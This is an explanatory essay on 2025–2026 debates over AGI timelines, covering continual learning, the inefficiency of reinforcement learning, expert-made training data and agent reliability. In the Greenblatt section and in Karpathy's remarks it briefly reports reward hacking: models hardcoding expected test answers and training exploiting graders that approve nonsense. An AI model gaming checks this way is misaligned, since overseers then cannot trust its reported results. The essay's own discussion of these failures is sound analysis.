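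Karpathy thought language models lacked a step that moves what they learn from the context window into their weights. He said a person builds up something like a context window during the day, and the brain distils some of it into its own weights during sleep. He suggested that a model could review a session, generate practice data from it, and train a small set of extra weights for each user. Patel asked whether continual learning might instead emerge by itself if developers rewarded models for success across many sessions. Karpathy was doubtful, because a model starts each session exactly where it started the last one.

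### Whether automated coders would get there first

Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied under the essay that this was "basically how I think about things as well". He put even odds on the take-off in *AI 2027* arriving by 2028, and on the superhuman coder arriving by early that year. He thought the coder was roughly as hard to build as Patel's tax agent, so their estimates for that milestone were less than a year apart. They disagreed more about learning on the job, for which Patel's estimate was 2032 and Kokotajlo's was the end of 2028.

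Kokotajlo argued that once AI could do all the coding at an AI company, algorithms would improve faster, and faster still once AI automated the rest of the research. An advance that would take until 2032 at the normal pace would then arrive later in 2028. *AI 2027* describes a version of this, in which a company fine-tunes its model on new data, more and more of it from real work, first every week and then every day. The company uses this clumsy method in early 2027 and replaces it with a better one by the middle of the year.

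The argument works only if the superhuman coder can arrive before on-the-job learning does. Patel held that models that cannot build up context will not work as real employees, and engineers at an AI company spend months learning its software and unwritten habits. If his claim applies to them too, the lack of on-the-job learning would also delay the automated coder, so the speed-up from that coder could not be used to solve the problem. The weekly fine-tuning Kokotajlo described was a partial answer, since it might give a coder enough knowledge of the company without its having to learn as people do. Nobody had shown in June 2025 whether it would.

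Kokotajlo had made much the same argument to Richard Ngo in 2023. Patel's essay gave him a new obstacle to apply it to.

### Greenblatt on a difference of degree

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of the essay. His median date for "things going crazy" was also about 2032, and he too doubted that companies would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress in AI. But he disagreed that reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from how people learn.

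He guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, through something like a reinforcement learning update in the brain. Sometimes a colleague tells them how it went, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. A developer could train an AI on the same two signals. The AI would learn less well than a person for two reasons, but he considered both matters of degree and expected AI to keep improving on them.

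One reason was self-checking. The AI has to judge its own work correctly even while training pushes it towards whatever the judge approves of. If a video editor's judge slightly overrates loud captions, training on its verdicts will make loud captions more and more common. Douglas had given Patel real examples of this in May. Models trained to pass automated tests had sometimes found the expected answers and written them into the code, and OpenAI had discovered that a user's thumbs-up could be a terrible reward signal. The other reason was sample efficiency, or how much the AI learns from each update. People often work out which step caused a failure, so a single bad result can teach them a lot.

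A difference of degree can still be large, and Greenblatt's median shows that he did not expect the gap to close quickly. But the lack of a solution mattered more to Patel's forecast. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models, so his date depended on someone finding one. Greenblatt saw two quantities that were already improving, and he thought better in-context learning might be the more likely route.

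He also argued that other weaknesses mattered more for most useful tasks. In software engineering, models could not match what people do in three hours, and he thought they usually failed because they were bad at acting as agents or simply confused. Three hours is too short for a lack of on-the-job learning to explain much of that. He accepted that a lack of learning might hold models back on Patel's own tasks, but thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would fix it. No company had turned this into an easy product because there were easier improvements to make elsewhere.

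His last point concerned computing power. He estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected that companies would soon train models with 10²⁷, about 3,300 times as many. If an AI could learn as much from each operation as a person does, one training run would contain thousands of lifetimes of learning and produce a vastly superhuman system. No such system existed, so either AI learned much less from its experience than people do, or it needed far more computing power per experience to match them. The lifetime figure is very uncertain, but even if it were a thousand times too low, the training run would still amount to about three lifetimes.

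An AI that learned as efficiently as the best people would far surpass them almost at once. Greenblatt expected companies to automate AI research completely before they built such a system. He thought they would make up for inefficient learning with many training environments, far more data than a person ever sees, and the ability to train a skill once and copy it. On this view, the most important changes do not depend on reaching Patel's 2032 milestone. Greenblatt also warned that if efficient learning turned out to need a great deal of computing power, the jump Patel expected afterwards might be slow.

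### Mowshowitz on effort and tools

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied to the essay almost paragraph by paragraph in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thought a lot of what Patel described was a "skill issue". He argued that if four paragraphs of Patel's rewriting were enough to teach a model his style, Patel could collect similar examples and put them in the context at the start of every session. He also thought Claude Code would be less likely to undo a hard-won optimisation if a comment in the code explained the reason for it, though he did not know whether this worked yet.

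Mowshowitz also attacked the saxophone analogy. A user can give a model hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, let it look up far more, have it write and run its own programs, and restart this student from exactly the same state as many times as necessary. He was confident that with enough work he could write a program to make a robot play the saxophone, which would solve the problem by another route. More generally, he expected AI to get round its lack of human-like learning at first by using tools that people don't have.

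Patel's 100 hours also looked small beside what it takes to train a person. Some employees cost more than they earn for years, and an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and several years of residency. Few companies had put comparable effort into training a model for one job, and Mowshowitz thought they would start to if general progress stalled. For the same reason he rejected the claim that existing models would not transform the economy. Companies could build their work around what the models do well. If a model does 60% of ten people's tasks and the rest can be combined into four jobs, six people are no longer needed. Patel's figure of under 25% holds only if the remaining tasks, which need experience, are spread too thinly across every job to be combined this way, and neither he nor Mowshowitz had data on whether they are.

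Mowshowitz argued that almost all the work of doing taxes breaks down into short steps that someone can check, such as finding a receipt or filling in a box, and that a developer can train an agent on each. He added that people set a low standard here too, since an accountant at a prestigious firm had once left his city tax off the return. Mowshowitz estimated that OpenAI had needed only about four months to build o1 once it knew that the idea worked, and had spent most of the two years coming up with the idea and committing to it. He would have bet on an earlier date than Patel for both milestones, though he wanted to settle the details of the 2032 one first.

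Mowshowitz suggested many fixes but had tested few of them, while Patel had tried to make his tools work and failed. That supports Patel on how useful the models were in June 2025, but less so on what a well-funded team could do with them, which neither man had tried. Mowshowitz later added, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, that he did not understand the focus on continual learning as something separate. He saw the difference between training and context as mainly a matter of sample efficiency, which is close to Greenblatt's position and to the subject Patel took up in December.

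Shorter reactions were mixed. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also gave long timelines a high probability, but he thought the lack of on-the-job learning was the sort of limitation that is real until someone discovers a trick that removes it, as reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning had removed an earlier one. Matt Reardon accused Patel of thinking that the work he knew best was unusually hard to automate. Herbie Bradley replied that most researchers he knew considered continual learning a big problem to solve before AGI.

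### An old limitation and a new experience

Models' inability to learn after release was already familiar by June 2025. Patel's Skeptic character had come close to naming it in 2023, and Steven Byrnes had made almost the same argument that year, so this limitation alone could not justify a later date for AGI.

Over the 100 hours, Patel learned firsthand how much the limitation hinders ordinary work, and that prompts and session summaries did not make up for it. The finding about summaries is the most likely to be new information, because coding agents that condensed their own sessions had only recently come into wide use, and someone in 2023 might reasonably have hoped that summaries would be enough. His evidence was limited, though, to one user, a few kinds of task, and a score out of ten that he gave himself.

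The lack of on-the-job learning in June 2025 also did little to separate short timelines from long ones. Kokotajlo, whose median date for on-the-job learning was four years earlier than Patel's, agreed with his description of the models, and *AI 2027* had not expected even a clumsy form of online learning until 2027. If models had already learned well on the job, that would have been strong evidence for short timelines, but the lack of it was about equally likely whether the ability would arrive in 2028 or 2032. The quality of the tools may have been slightly more informative, since Kokotajlo wrote in the comments that agents were not quite as good as he had expected a year earlier. The two men's medians differed because they disagreed about how much automated coding would speed up research, and Patel's transcripts had no bearing on that.

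Patel also reported evidence for shorter timelines. He was struck by how o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 broke problems down and corrected themselves, and by Claude Code building a working application from a vague description in ten minutes. He thought some people were too pessimistic because they had not tried the best models in their own areas of expertise. He wrote that his timelines had lengthened on balance, but he had not previously published a date for either milestone, so the size of the change is unknown. His estimate in *Will scaling work?* was for AGI, which is a different milestone.

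## August to December 2025 and the argument from inefficient learning

Patel's June essay was about models that stop learning after release. Over the following months, he and several researchers argued that models also learn very little from each attempt during training. By then AI companies had moved much of their effort from ever larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning on checkable problems (RLVR), so the efficiency of RLVR mattered for AGI forecasts.

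### GPT-5 and the hope that skills would carry over

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had hoped for a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and were disappointed, partly because the software that chose a version of the model for each question broke down on launch day.

GPT-5's test scores were close to what past progress implied. METR put its 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with an hour and a half for o3, released in April. METR's long-run trend at the time was a doubling every seven months, which would take o3's figure to about 2 hours 10 minutes by August. People who had expected RLVR to push progress well above the trend therefore had a reason to lengthen their timelines, as Ryan Greenblatt did, while those who already expected the trend to continue learned little.

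RLVR rewards habits that sound general, such as checking an answer or abandoning an approach that isn't working, and this was partly why people hoped that skills from maths and code would carry over to messier work. By late 2025 these habits seemed to be carrying over only weakly. In an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel asked how models could be world-class at coding competitions and still leave entirely foreseeable bugs in ordinary software. He suggested that training rewards any working that ends in a correct answer, whether the model thought the problem through or matched it to a familiar type. Matching is simpler, so it appears more often in the model's early attempts and training reinforces it, while careful general reasoning appears too rarely to be reinforced much.

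Progress may also have been uneven because companies worked hardest on the skills that paid best. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in April, Karpathy attributed the dramatic improvement in coding both to the fact that a program can check the results and to business customers valuing the work so much that most of a company's team concentrates on it. Weak progress in writing could therefore mean that skills didn't carry over, or that few people had tried to improve writing. A direct test would train one copy of a model on maths and code, leave another copy alone, and compare them on unrelated work. The arguments of late 2025 relied on less direct evidence.

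### At most one bit per attempt

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem that it solves half the time, and writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers. The training algorithm receives only a mark of right or wrong, and information theory limits how much the mark can tell it. If p is the chance of passing, the average information in a pass-or-fail result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

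A pass-or-fail result gives the most information, one bit on average, when the pass rate is 50%. At a pass rate of 1% or 99% it gives about 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected one, and at one in 100,000 it gives about 0.0002 bits. The length of the attempt doesn't affect these amounts, so a month-long project marked pass or fail also gives at most one bit on average.

Pretraining supplies far more information than reinforcement learning because the algorithm is given the actual next token. If the model gave that token a probability of q, the token supplies −log₂ q bits. Patel's example was an untrained model completing "The sky is". In pretraining, the algorithm learns at once that the next word is "blue", which is worth 16.6 bits if the model had given "blue" one chance in 100,000. In reinforcement learning, it learns only that guesses such as "halcyon" and "serendipity"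 were wrong, and it might need around 100,000 guesses to reach the right word.

Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares how much information models can learn from pretraining and from reinforcement learning (RL). Ord estimated that each token offers about 3 bits late in pretraining, when most words are fairly predictable. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of pretraining offer 30,000 bits, while RL on a maths problem of the same length offers at most one. He guessed that o3 produced about a million tokens per attempt on software tasks it could complete half the time, which put the ratio on the order of a million to one.

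Ord checked his 3-bit figure against GPT-4, which he took to have about 10¹² weights and to have been trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or roughly 3 bits of storage per token. Patel's figures for Llama 3 give only 0.07 bits per token, and a model cannot retain more than it can store. Using the Llama figure lowers the ratio to about 700 to one for the maths problem and 70,000 to one for the software task. The gap is still very large, but its size depends heavily on the choice of model.

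Low information also makes learning noisy. When an attempt succeeds, the algorithm makes every step in it more likely, including any wrong turns. These errors average out only over many attempts. Karpathy told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October that this was like "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who solves a hard problem goes back over the working and decides which parts were useful, and Karpathy knew of nothing equivalent in the training of language models. Another model could mark each step, but he said that the model in training soon finds nonsense that the marker approves of. He called reinforcement learning terrible, but thought everything before it was much worse.

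Ord and Patel both saw limits to the argument. A ceiling on information doesn't measure how much a model learns, and a developer can raise it by giving partial marks, although Ord doubted that a model could get more than a few useful bits out of them. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether software works is almost always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of little use. Patel added that internet text rarely includes the thinking behind a piece of work, so a model can't learn from it how to notice and correct its own mistakes. The gains from o1 to o3 were far larger than a count of bits would predict.

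The formula is decades old, and LeCun was complaining about the huge number of trials in reinforcement learning before the reasoning models existed. The limit became important in practice in 2025 because the attempts became much longer and the companies came to depend on reinforcement learning.

Ord suspected that relying on reinforcement learning would make models' improvements narrower. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had selected, from Ming dynasty politics to fashion advice, so a better score on one test usually meant improvement elsewhere. Reinforcement learning had often produced narrow experts instead, such as a DeepMind program that was superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe against a child. He expected new models to surprise their developers with new abilities less often than GPT-3 and GPT-4 had. He presented this as a hypothesis, which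 later models could contradict.

### Ord's estimates of where the gains came from

A reasoning model can improve on its predecessor because training made it better, or because it spends longer on each question. Companies pay for training once but pay for thinking time whenever someone uses the model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate these two sources of improvement with public data.

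He used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, which can run with different limits on its thinking. He plotted its score against the number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic scale, and the points fell close to a straight line. He assumed that Anthropic had built 3.7 Sonnet from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score was slightly below that line. On that assumption, the gap between the older model's score and the line is the gain from training when both models write the same number of tokens, and the rest of the rise, along the line, comes from writing more.

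| Test | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer working | Share from longer working |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers on MATH level 5 used up to 30 times as many tokens and cost about 30 times as much. Epoch AI had earlier used the same data to suggest that training and thinking contributed about equally. It had attributed the reasoning model's performance with thinking switched off to training alone, but Ord pointed out that even then the model's answers were about twice as long as the older model's.

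Ord's shares come from one pair of models at one company. They also depend on how one assigns credit. Reinforcement learning taught the model to make use of such long working, so one could reasonably credit it with all 34 points on MATH level 5. Ord's division is more useful for estimating what the next improvement will cost.

Later in October, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimated how much more reinforcement learning the companies would need. His main evidence was a pair of graphs that OpenAI had published with o1. Both show its score on the AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, one against the computing power used for reinforcement learning and the other against the computing power used to answer. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell that each covered a hundredfold increase. Using a hundred times more computing power to answer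 raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using a hundred times more for training raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take two successive hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times as much computing power.

He checked this against OpenAI's launch video for o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase in training raised the score from about 26% to 88%. A further check is that tenfold more training should improve performance about as much as threefold more thinking. OpenAI's charts fit that, as o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to match its performance, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5.

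To estimate this for a whole generation of models, he started with the jumps between GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining. Earlier estimates suggested that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining takes about 1,000 times more thinking. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, so it would have to increase about a millionfold. Patel and others quoted this figure as "1,000,000x".

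Ord thought the companies had avoided this cost so far only because they had started with so little reinforcement learning. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raises the total for training from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 2, and a third raises it to 11, which is 5.5 times the previous total. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 already used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and Ord thought the other leading companies were close to that point. He concluded that there might be one more inexpensive jump beyond GPT-5. Another millionfold increase from Grok 4 would take about five years of the world's electricity.

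The one-bit limit alone does not explain these slopes. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computing power as pretraining, its curve would sit further to the right but rise just as steeply. For the curve to rise more slowly, the information gained per unit of computing power must fall during training, as it would if attempts became longer. If the length of attempts grows in proportion to their number, computing power grows as the square of the information received, so 100 times the information takes 10,000 times the computing power. This accounts for only part of the factor of a million.

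### How much the extra spending matters

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees with this analysis that extra thinking is often cheaper than extra training when a model can already solve a task with more thinking, and that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models reason for longer. But it disputes how long the extra cost lasts and how well anyone outside the companies can know the slope.

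The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, so the cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months. Epoch AI put the general rate very roughly at five to ten times a year, as companies train smaller models to copy larger ones and buy more efficient chips. At the upper end, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Ord had also studied how the cost of METR's tasks grew with time horizons, but he included only models that were the best available at their release, so he left out this later fall in price. Whether a high initial price matters also depends on what a person would charge for the same work, a point Epoch AI credits to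 Greenblatt.

Benchmarks may exaggerate the fall. Epoch AI says that smaller models trained to copy larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle in other uses. It also says that below some size a model may be unable to act as a capable agent.

The objection to Ord's figure of a million is stronger. He read the slopes behind it from a few points on charts without numbers, for models whose developers had little reason yet to make reinforcement learning more efficient. In a study of smaller models, one training algorithm gained more than twice as much as another from the same increase in computing power. If a better algorithm doubled Ord's slope, reinforcement learning would scale as well as thinking does, and his estimate of the computing power needed for a generation of progress would fall from a millionfold increase to a thousandfold one.

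By March 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had tentatively put the 50% time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks at somewhere between a month and several years. It also expected a large increase in training that year, mostly in pretraining, with large returns. Both points fit poorly with Ord's warning that the companies might have lost the ability to turn more computing power into more intelligence. But they don't confirm the hope that RLVR would carry over to everything, because the estimate covers the kind of work that a program can check.

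### Sutton and Sutskever

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, thought that language models were the wrong place to start. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that a language model learns what a person said in a given situation, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. He argued that a model that only imitates has no goal, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong. Patel objected that a model will predict a user's response if asked. Sutton answered that this isn't a prediction in any meaningful sense, because the model won't change when it turns out to be wrong.

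Patel then suggested that the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad must have had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that they had a goal of that sort but thought maths was a special case, because a mathematician can work out the consequences of assumptions by calculation, whereas people have to discover the consequences of actions in the physical world by trying things.

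His alternative avoids the one-bit problem. In chess, the agent learns to estimate its chance of winning from any position, and when it captures a piece and that estimate rises, the rise rewards the capture immediately. An entrepreneur can likewise learn from signs of progress long before she sells her company. The agent also uses everything it observes to build a model of what its actions lead to. Patel made a similar point about people in his own essay, noting that very little of what an experienced founder knows comes from the single fact that her last company succeeded or failed.

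Sutton thought the world was too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. An employee becomes useful by learning the habits of particular clients and colleagues, which no general training could include. He was also pessimistic about skills carrying over from one situation to another: "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." He thought the standard training algorithm finds a solution to the problems it has seen, but nothing in it favours a solution that will also work on new ones. When a model did generalise, he credited the researchers who had adjusted it until it did. Patel offered coding agents as a counterexample, since there are many ways to write a program and the agents were increasingly choosing ones that engineers liked, but Sutton again credited the researchers.

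Sutton was restating a view he had held for years. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In the interview, he said he was content to be out of step with his field for decades. The one relevant surprise he mentioned was how good neural networks had turned out to be at language, which is, if anything, evidence against his view.

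Even if Sutton is right about how intelligence ought to work, that does not establish when AGI will arrive. Patel replied afterward that imitation is a kind of reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts one token. He compared language models to fossil fuels, which were not a dead end even though they would run out. He expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas.

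In November, Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever thought that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He described asking a model to fix a bug, which it did by introducing a second, and then asking it to fix the second, which brought back the first. He compared the models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learned every technique, and said that a student who did well after only 100 hours would probably have a better career. He suspected that companies made the problem worse by choosing training tasks with the published tests in mind.

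Sutskever estimated that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then to become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. His example of the bug was an observation about current products, but his explanation is close to what Chollet had argued in 2019 with his table of stored game moves. He did not derive the range from the example or the explanation, and it is wide enough that both a forecaster with short timelines and a sceptic could accept part of it.

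### What expert-made data implies

AI researcher Beren Millidge had drawn a conclusion about timelines from how companies were producing their training data. Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", which is everything else. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, published on 2 August 2025, Millidge argued that most algorithmic progress came from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts better data as algorithmic progress and calls the term a bit of a misnomer.

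His main example was Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He considered its design and training method practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, and attributed almost all of its far better performance to its data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge quantities of artificial maths, code and multiple-choice questions. He compared Llama 2 to a child who has wandered in from the jungle, and Qwen3 to a child who does better on an exam because its parents have prepared it since birth, not because it is more gifted.

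Much of the newer data came from people. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell this data, each had revenue of about $1 billion a year, and as far as Millidge could tell, most of it came from the large AI companies. The two sellers paid doctors and scientists to write questions and work through the answers, and built exact copies of websites such as Airbnb for agents to practise on. This reminded Millidge of the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software by hand. He moved "slightly towards longer AI timelines" because he thought a system that needs so much help must lack the core ability to learn that AGI requires. He also thought that teaching a model every human skill this way would be very slow and expensive.

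Millidge warned that his argument was "theoretically just vibes", since he had presented no detailed evidence. He proposed testing it by training a 2022 design and a 2025 design, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with the same computing power, to see whether the design or the data mattered more. He would have bet heavily on the data. He also saw signs that real improvements in algorithms were beginning to speed up, which would favour earlier dates for AGI.

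Millidge gave one of the clearest explanations in this period of why a speaker had changed an estimate. He had seen the companies' demand for expert-made data grow, and he adjusted his estimate slightly in response. How much he should have adjusted it depends on whether a company close to AGI would have bought less of such data.

### Patel's argument from the companies' own behaviour

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) used that question to argue for later dates. He pointed to an industry that builds practice environments to teach models to use web browsers or make financial models in Excel. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, this work is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. People don't rehearse every piece of software they might use. He saw the same contrast in robotics, where a person can learn to control existing robots with little practice,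 while companies had to collect recordings from thousands of homes to teach a robot to fold laundry.

One reply is that training a skill once is cheaper than having a model learn it again for every customer. Suppose an Excel environment costs a developer $10 million, and a model able to learn on the job would need $1,000 of computing power and supervision to learn Excel for each customer. With 100,000 customers, learning on the job would cost $100 million, so even a developer that fully expected such models to arrive would still buy the environment.

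But this assumes that each copy has to learn separately. Patel himself expected copies to pool what they learn, in which case one copy could learn Excel for $1,000 and pass the skill on to the others. The environment would then be a waste of money. For common skills, training once is cheaper only if the future learner is expensive or its copies share what they learn poorly.

A better reply is about timing. A company that expects a human-like learner in three years can sell Excel skills in the meantime, and its competitors will sell them if it doesn't. The sums are also modest, since Millidge noted that the companies spent much less on data than on computing power. So the purchases are good evidence that the companies did not expect such a learner within a few months, but weak evidence on whether it would come in 2028 or 2035, because a company with either date in mind would probably have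 bought the environments.

Patel accepted that it makes sense to build in fluency with common tools, but his answer concerned skills that are useful in only one place. At a dinner, a biologist had told him that part of her job was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher said that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and nobody will pay to build a separate training process for every such detail. He argued that people are valuable because their employers don't have to build these processes for them. The objection about cost does not refute this part of his argument, since no other employer would share the expense of training a skill that only one needs. However, his claim that no fixed set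 of skills could automate even one whole job depends on how much of a typical job consists of such skills, which he did not measure.

Another reply, close to the one Kokotajlo had made in June, was that automated researchers would discover how to make models learn like people. Patel found this very implausible, because such a researcher would lack a child's ability to learn and would have to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. But engineers often build things that can do what they can't, and chess programs beat their own programmers long ago. As in June, it was unclear whether a system that learns poorly on the job could do the research at all.

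Patel also argued that automating research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so companies that were teaching this must expect models to keep generalising badly. But these companies may equally have wanted to sell the slide-making ability to consultants to help pay for the computers on which they hope to automate research.

Patel had already denied in June that cautious managers were keeping companies from relying on AI. Now, borrowing a point from Steven Byrnes, he wrote that skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away, and that a model with human abilities should be easier to hire than a person because it could read a company's entire archive in minutes. AI revenue was small compared with the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year, and he took this as evidence that the models lacked the necessary abilities.

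He defined AGI here as AI able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely, and expected it "in the next decade or two". He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, until about 2030 to 2035, although some company would probably release a first version in 2026 and competitors would soon copy it. In June, he had given even odds on an AI that learns on the job as well as a person by 2032, near the middle of that range. Six months later, after absorbing Ord's figures, Millidge's account of the data industry and long conversations with Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever, he had more reasons for his estimate of continual learning but had barely changed the date.

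## October 2025 and the argument from unreliable agents

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that he expected a "decade of agents", and agents' inability to learn on the job was one of several reasons he gave. He was answering people in the industry who had called 2025 the year of agents, a slogan Zvi Mowshowitz credited to Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, among others. Karpathy used coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex every day and called them extremely impressive, but he objected to how soon people expected agents to do everything else.

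### Agents as employees

Karpathy compared an agent to an employee or intern. He asked Patel when he would rather give work to Claude or Codex than to his staff. He said agents couldn't do that work yet because they weren't intelligent enough, were too limited outside text, couldn't operate ordinary software through the screen, and didn't remember what they were told. He thought it would take about a decade to work through these problems.

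Patel asked Karpathy why he had said a decade, since Patel could not have said whether continual learning would take 5 years or 50. Karpathy said the number was an intuition. He had spent about 15 years in the field hearing predictions and seeing how they turned out. The problems seemed to him solvable but difficult, and he said "it just feels like a decade to me".

Some of that experience came from working on Universe, an early OpenAI project to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys almost at random, so it rarely earned a reward and had little to learn from. He later concluded that such agents first needed language models, which bring a broad understanding of the world before reinforcement learning starts. He thought the field had tried to build full agents too early more than once.

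How far away agents are depends on what counts as an agent. Willison, who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before, pointed out that Karpathy was using a different definition. Willison agreed that agents able to replace a person and learn on the job were not coming in 2025, but said that coding agents that are good at running tools in a loop "are here already".

Karpathy's standard for an agent is close to his standard for AGI. He defined AGI as he remembered OpenAI defining it at the start, as a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better. He complained that people now exclude physical work, and guessed that the remaining work makes up only 10% to 20% of the economy. An agent that could do any job an employee does at a computer would meet this narrower definition, so "the decade of agents" and "AGI is a decade away" are nearly the same forecast.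 Mowshowitz suspected this. He thought a decade was "an eternity" to wait for useful agents, but a less strange estimate for full AGI. He agreed that calling 2025 the year of agents was premature, and suggested that 2026 might be the year when people got a lot of value from agents outside coding.

### Coding agents and nanochat

Karpathy also had evidence from writing nanochat, which he had just released. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code cover every step of building a small imitation of ChatGPT. The project took him a little over a month, and he found that coding agents hindered him more than they helped for most of the work.

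The training program runs on eight chips, which have to combine their results after each step. Programmers normally use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written a simpler one. The agents kept trying to put the standard component back. They also added error handling he didn't want and called outdated functions. They did help him write a routine report and rewrite one component in Rust, a language he knew less well. He already had a version of that component in another language that he fully understood, and tests to check the Rust version against.

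Patel saw that this mattered for forecasts like *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up AI research by writing new research code. Karpathy agreed that it was one reason his timelines were longer, since the models were "not very good at code that has never been written before". Mowshowitz accepted this as evidence for longer timelines, though he presumed that Karpathy's projects were unusually hard for a model and that his standards were unusually high. The evidence came from one programmer and one project, and Karpathy changed his opinion of coding agents within months.

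### The march of nines

Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022 and took many of his intuitions from it. A truck at Carnegie Mellon University had driven itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, a friend took Karpathy for a ride in an early Waymo car, which drove around Palo Alto without a mistake. He thought the product was very close, but it took many more years, and in 2025 he still didn't consider self-driving finished.

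He explained the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. In his experience, each nine took the same amount of work, and Tesla had managed two or three in his five years there. He thought serious software has the same problem, because a single mistake can open a security hole and leak millions of people's Social Security numbers.

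Each extra nine of reliability matters more on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step it succeeds about 90% of the time, and at 99.99% about 99%. LeCun had used the same formula against language models in 2023, with words instead of steps. Both arguments are weakened by the assumption that the system never recovers from an error.

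Checking an agent's work can add a nine of reliability without a better model. If automated tests catch nine in ten of the agent's errors and the agent fixes those, a 1% error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Programmers have many such tests, but someone editing a podcast or answering a client's email has few, so the effort needed to add a nine may differ a lot between jobs.

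Patel doubted that the history of self-driving would repeat itself. He argued that much of the time had gone into teaching cars to perceive the world and to have some common sense, which language models now provide from the start, so taking these models into a new field would be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. He also noted that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy granted that software spreads much more easily than anything physical, but he wasn't sure how much the models provided from the start, and thought they still had many gaps.

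Mowshowitz objected mainly to Karpathy's assumption about the pace of progress. When Patel asked what AI would look like in ten years, Karpathy had looked back ten years and assumed a similar amount of change. He had once retrained LeCun's 1989 network for reading digits with techniques from 33 years later, which halved its errors, but going further took ten times the data and much longer training. He concluded that data, hardware and algorithms all have to improve together. Mowshowitz thought it "rather crazy" to expect the decade after 2025 to resemble the one before it, given how fast investment had grown and how much AI was already helping to build AI. If the industry does more work every year, each nine could take the same amount of work but fewer years.

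### How METR measures the length of a task

METR's time horizons offer a way to check how fast AI agents gain nines of reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, near the middle of the range. One of the longest tasks was an eight-hour job to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

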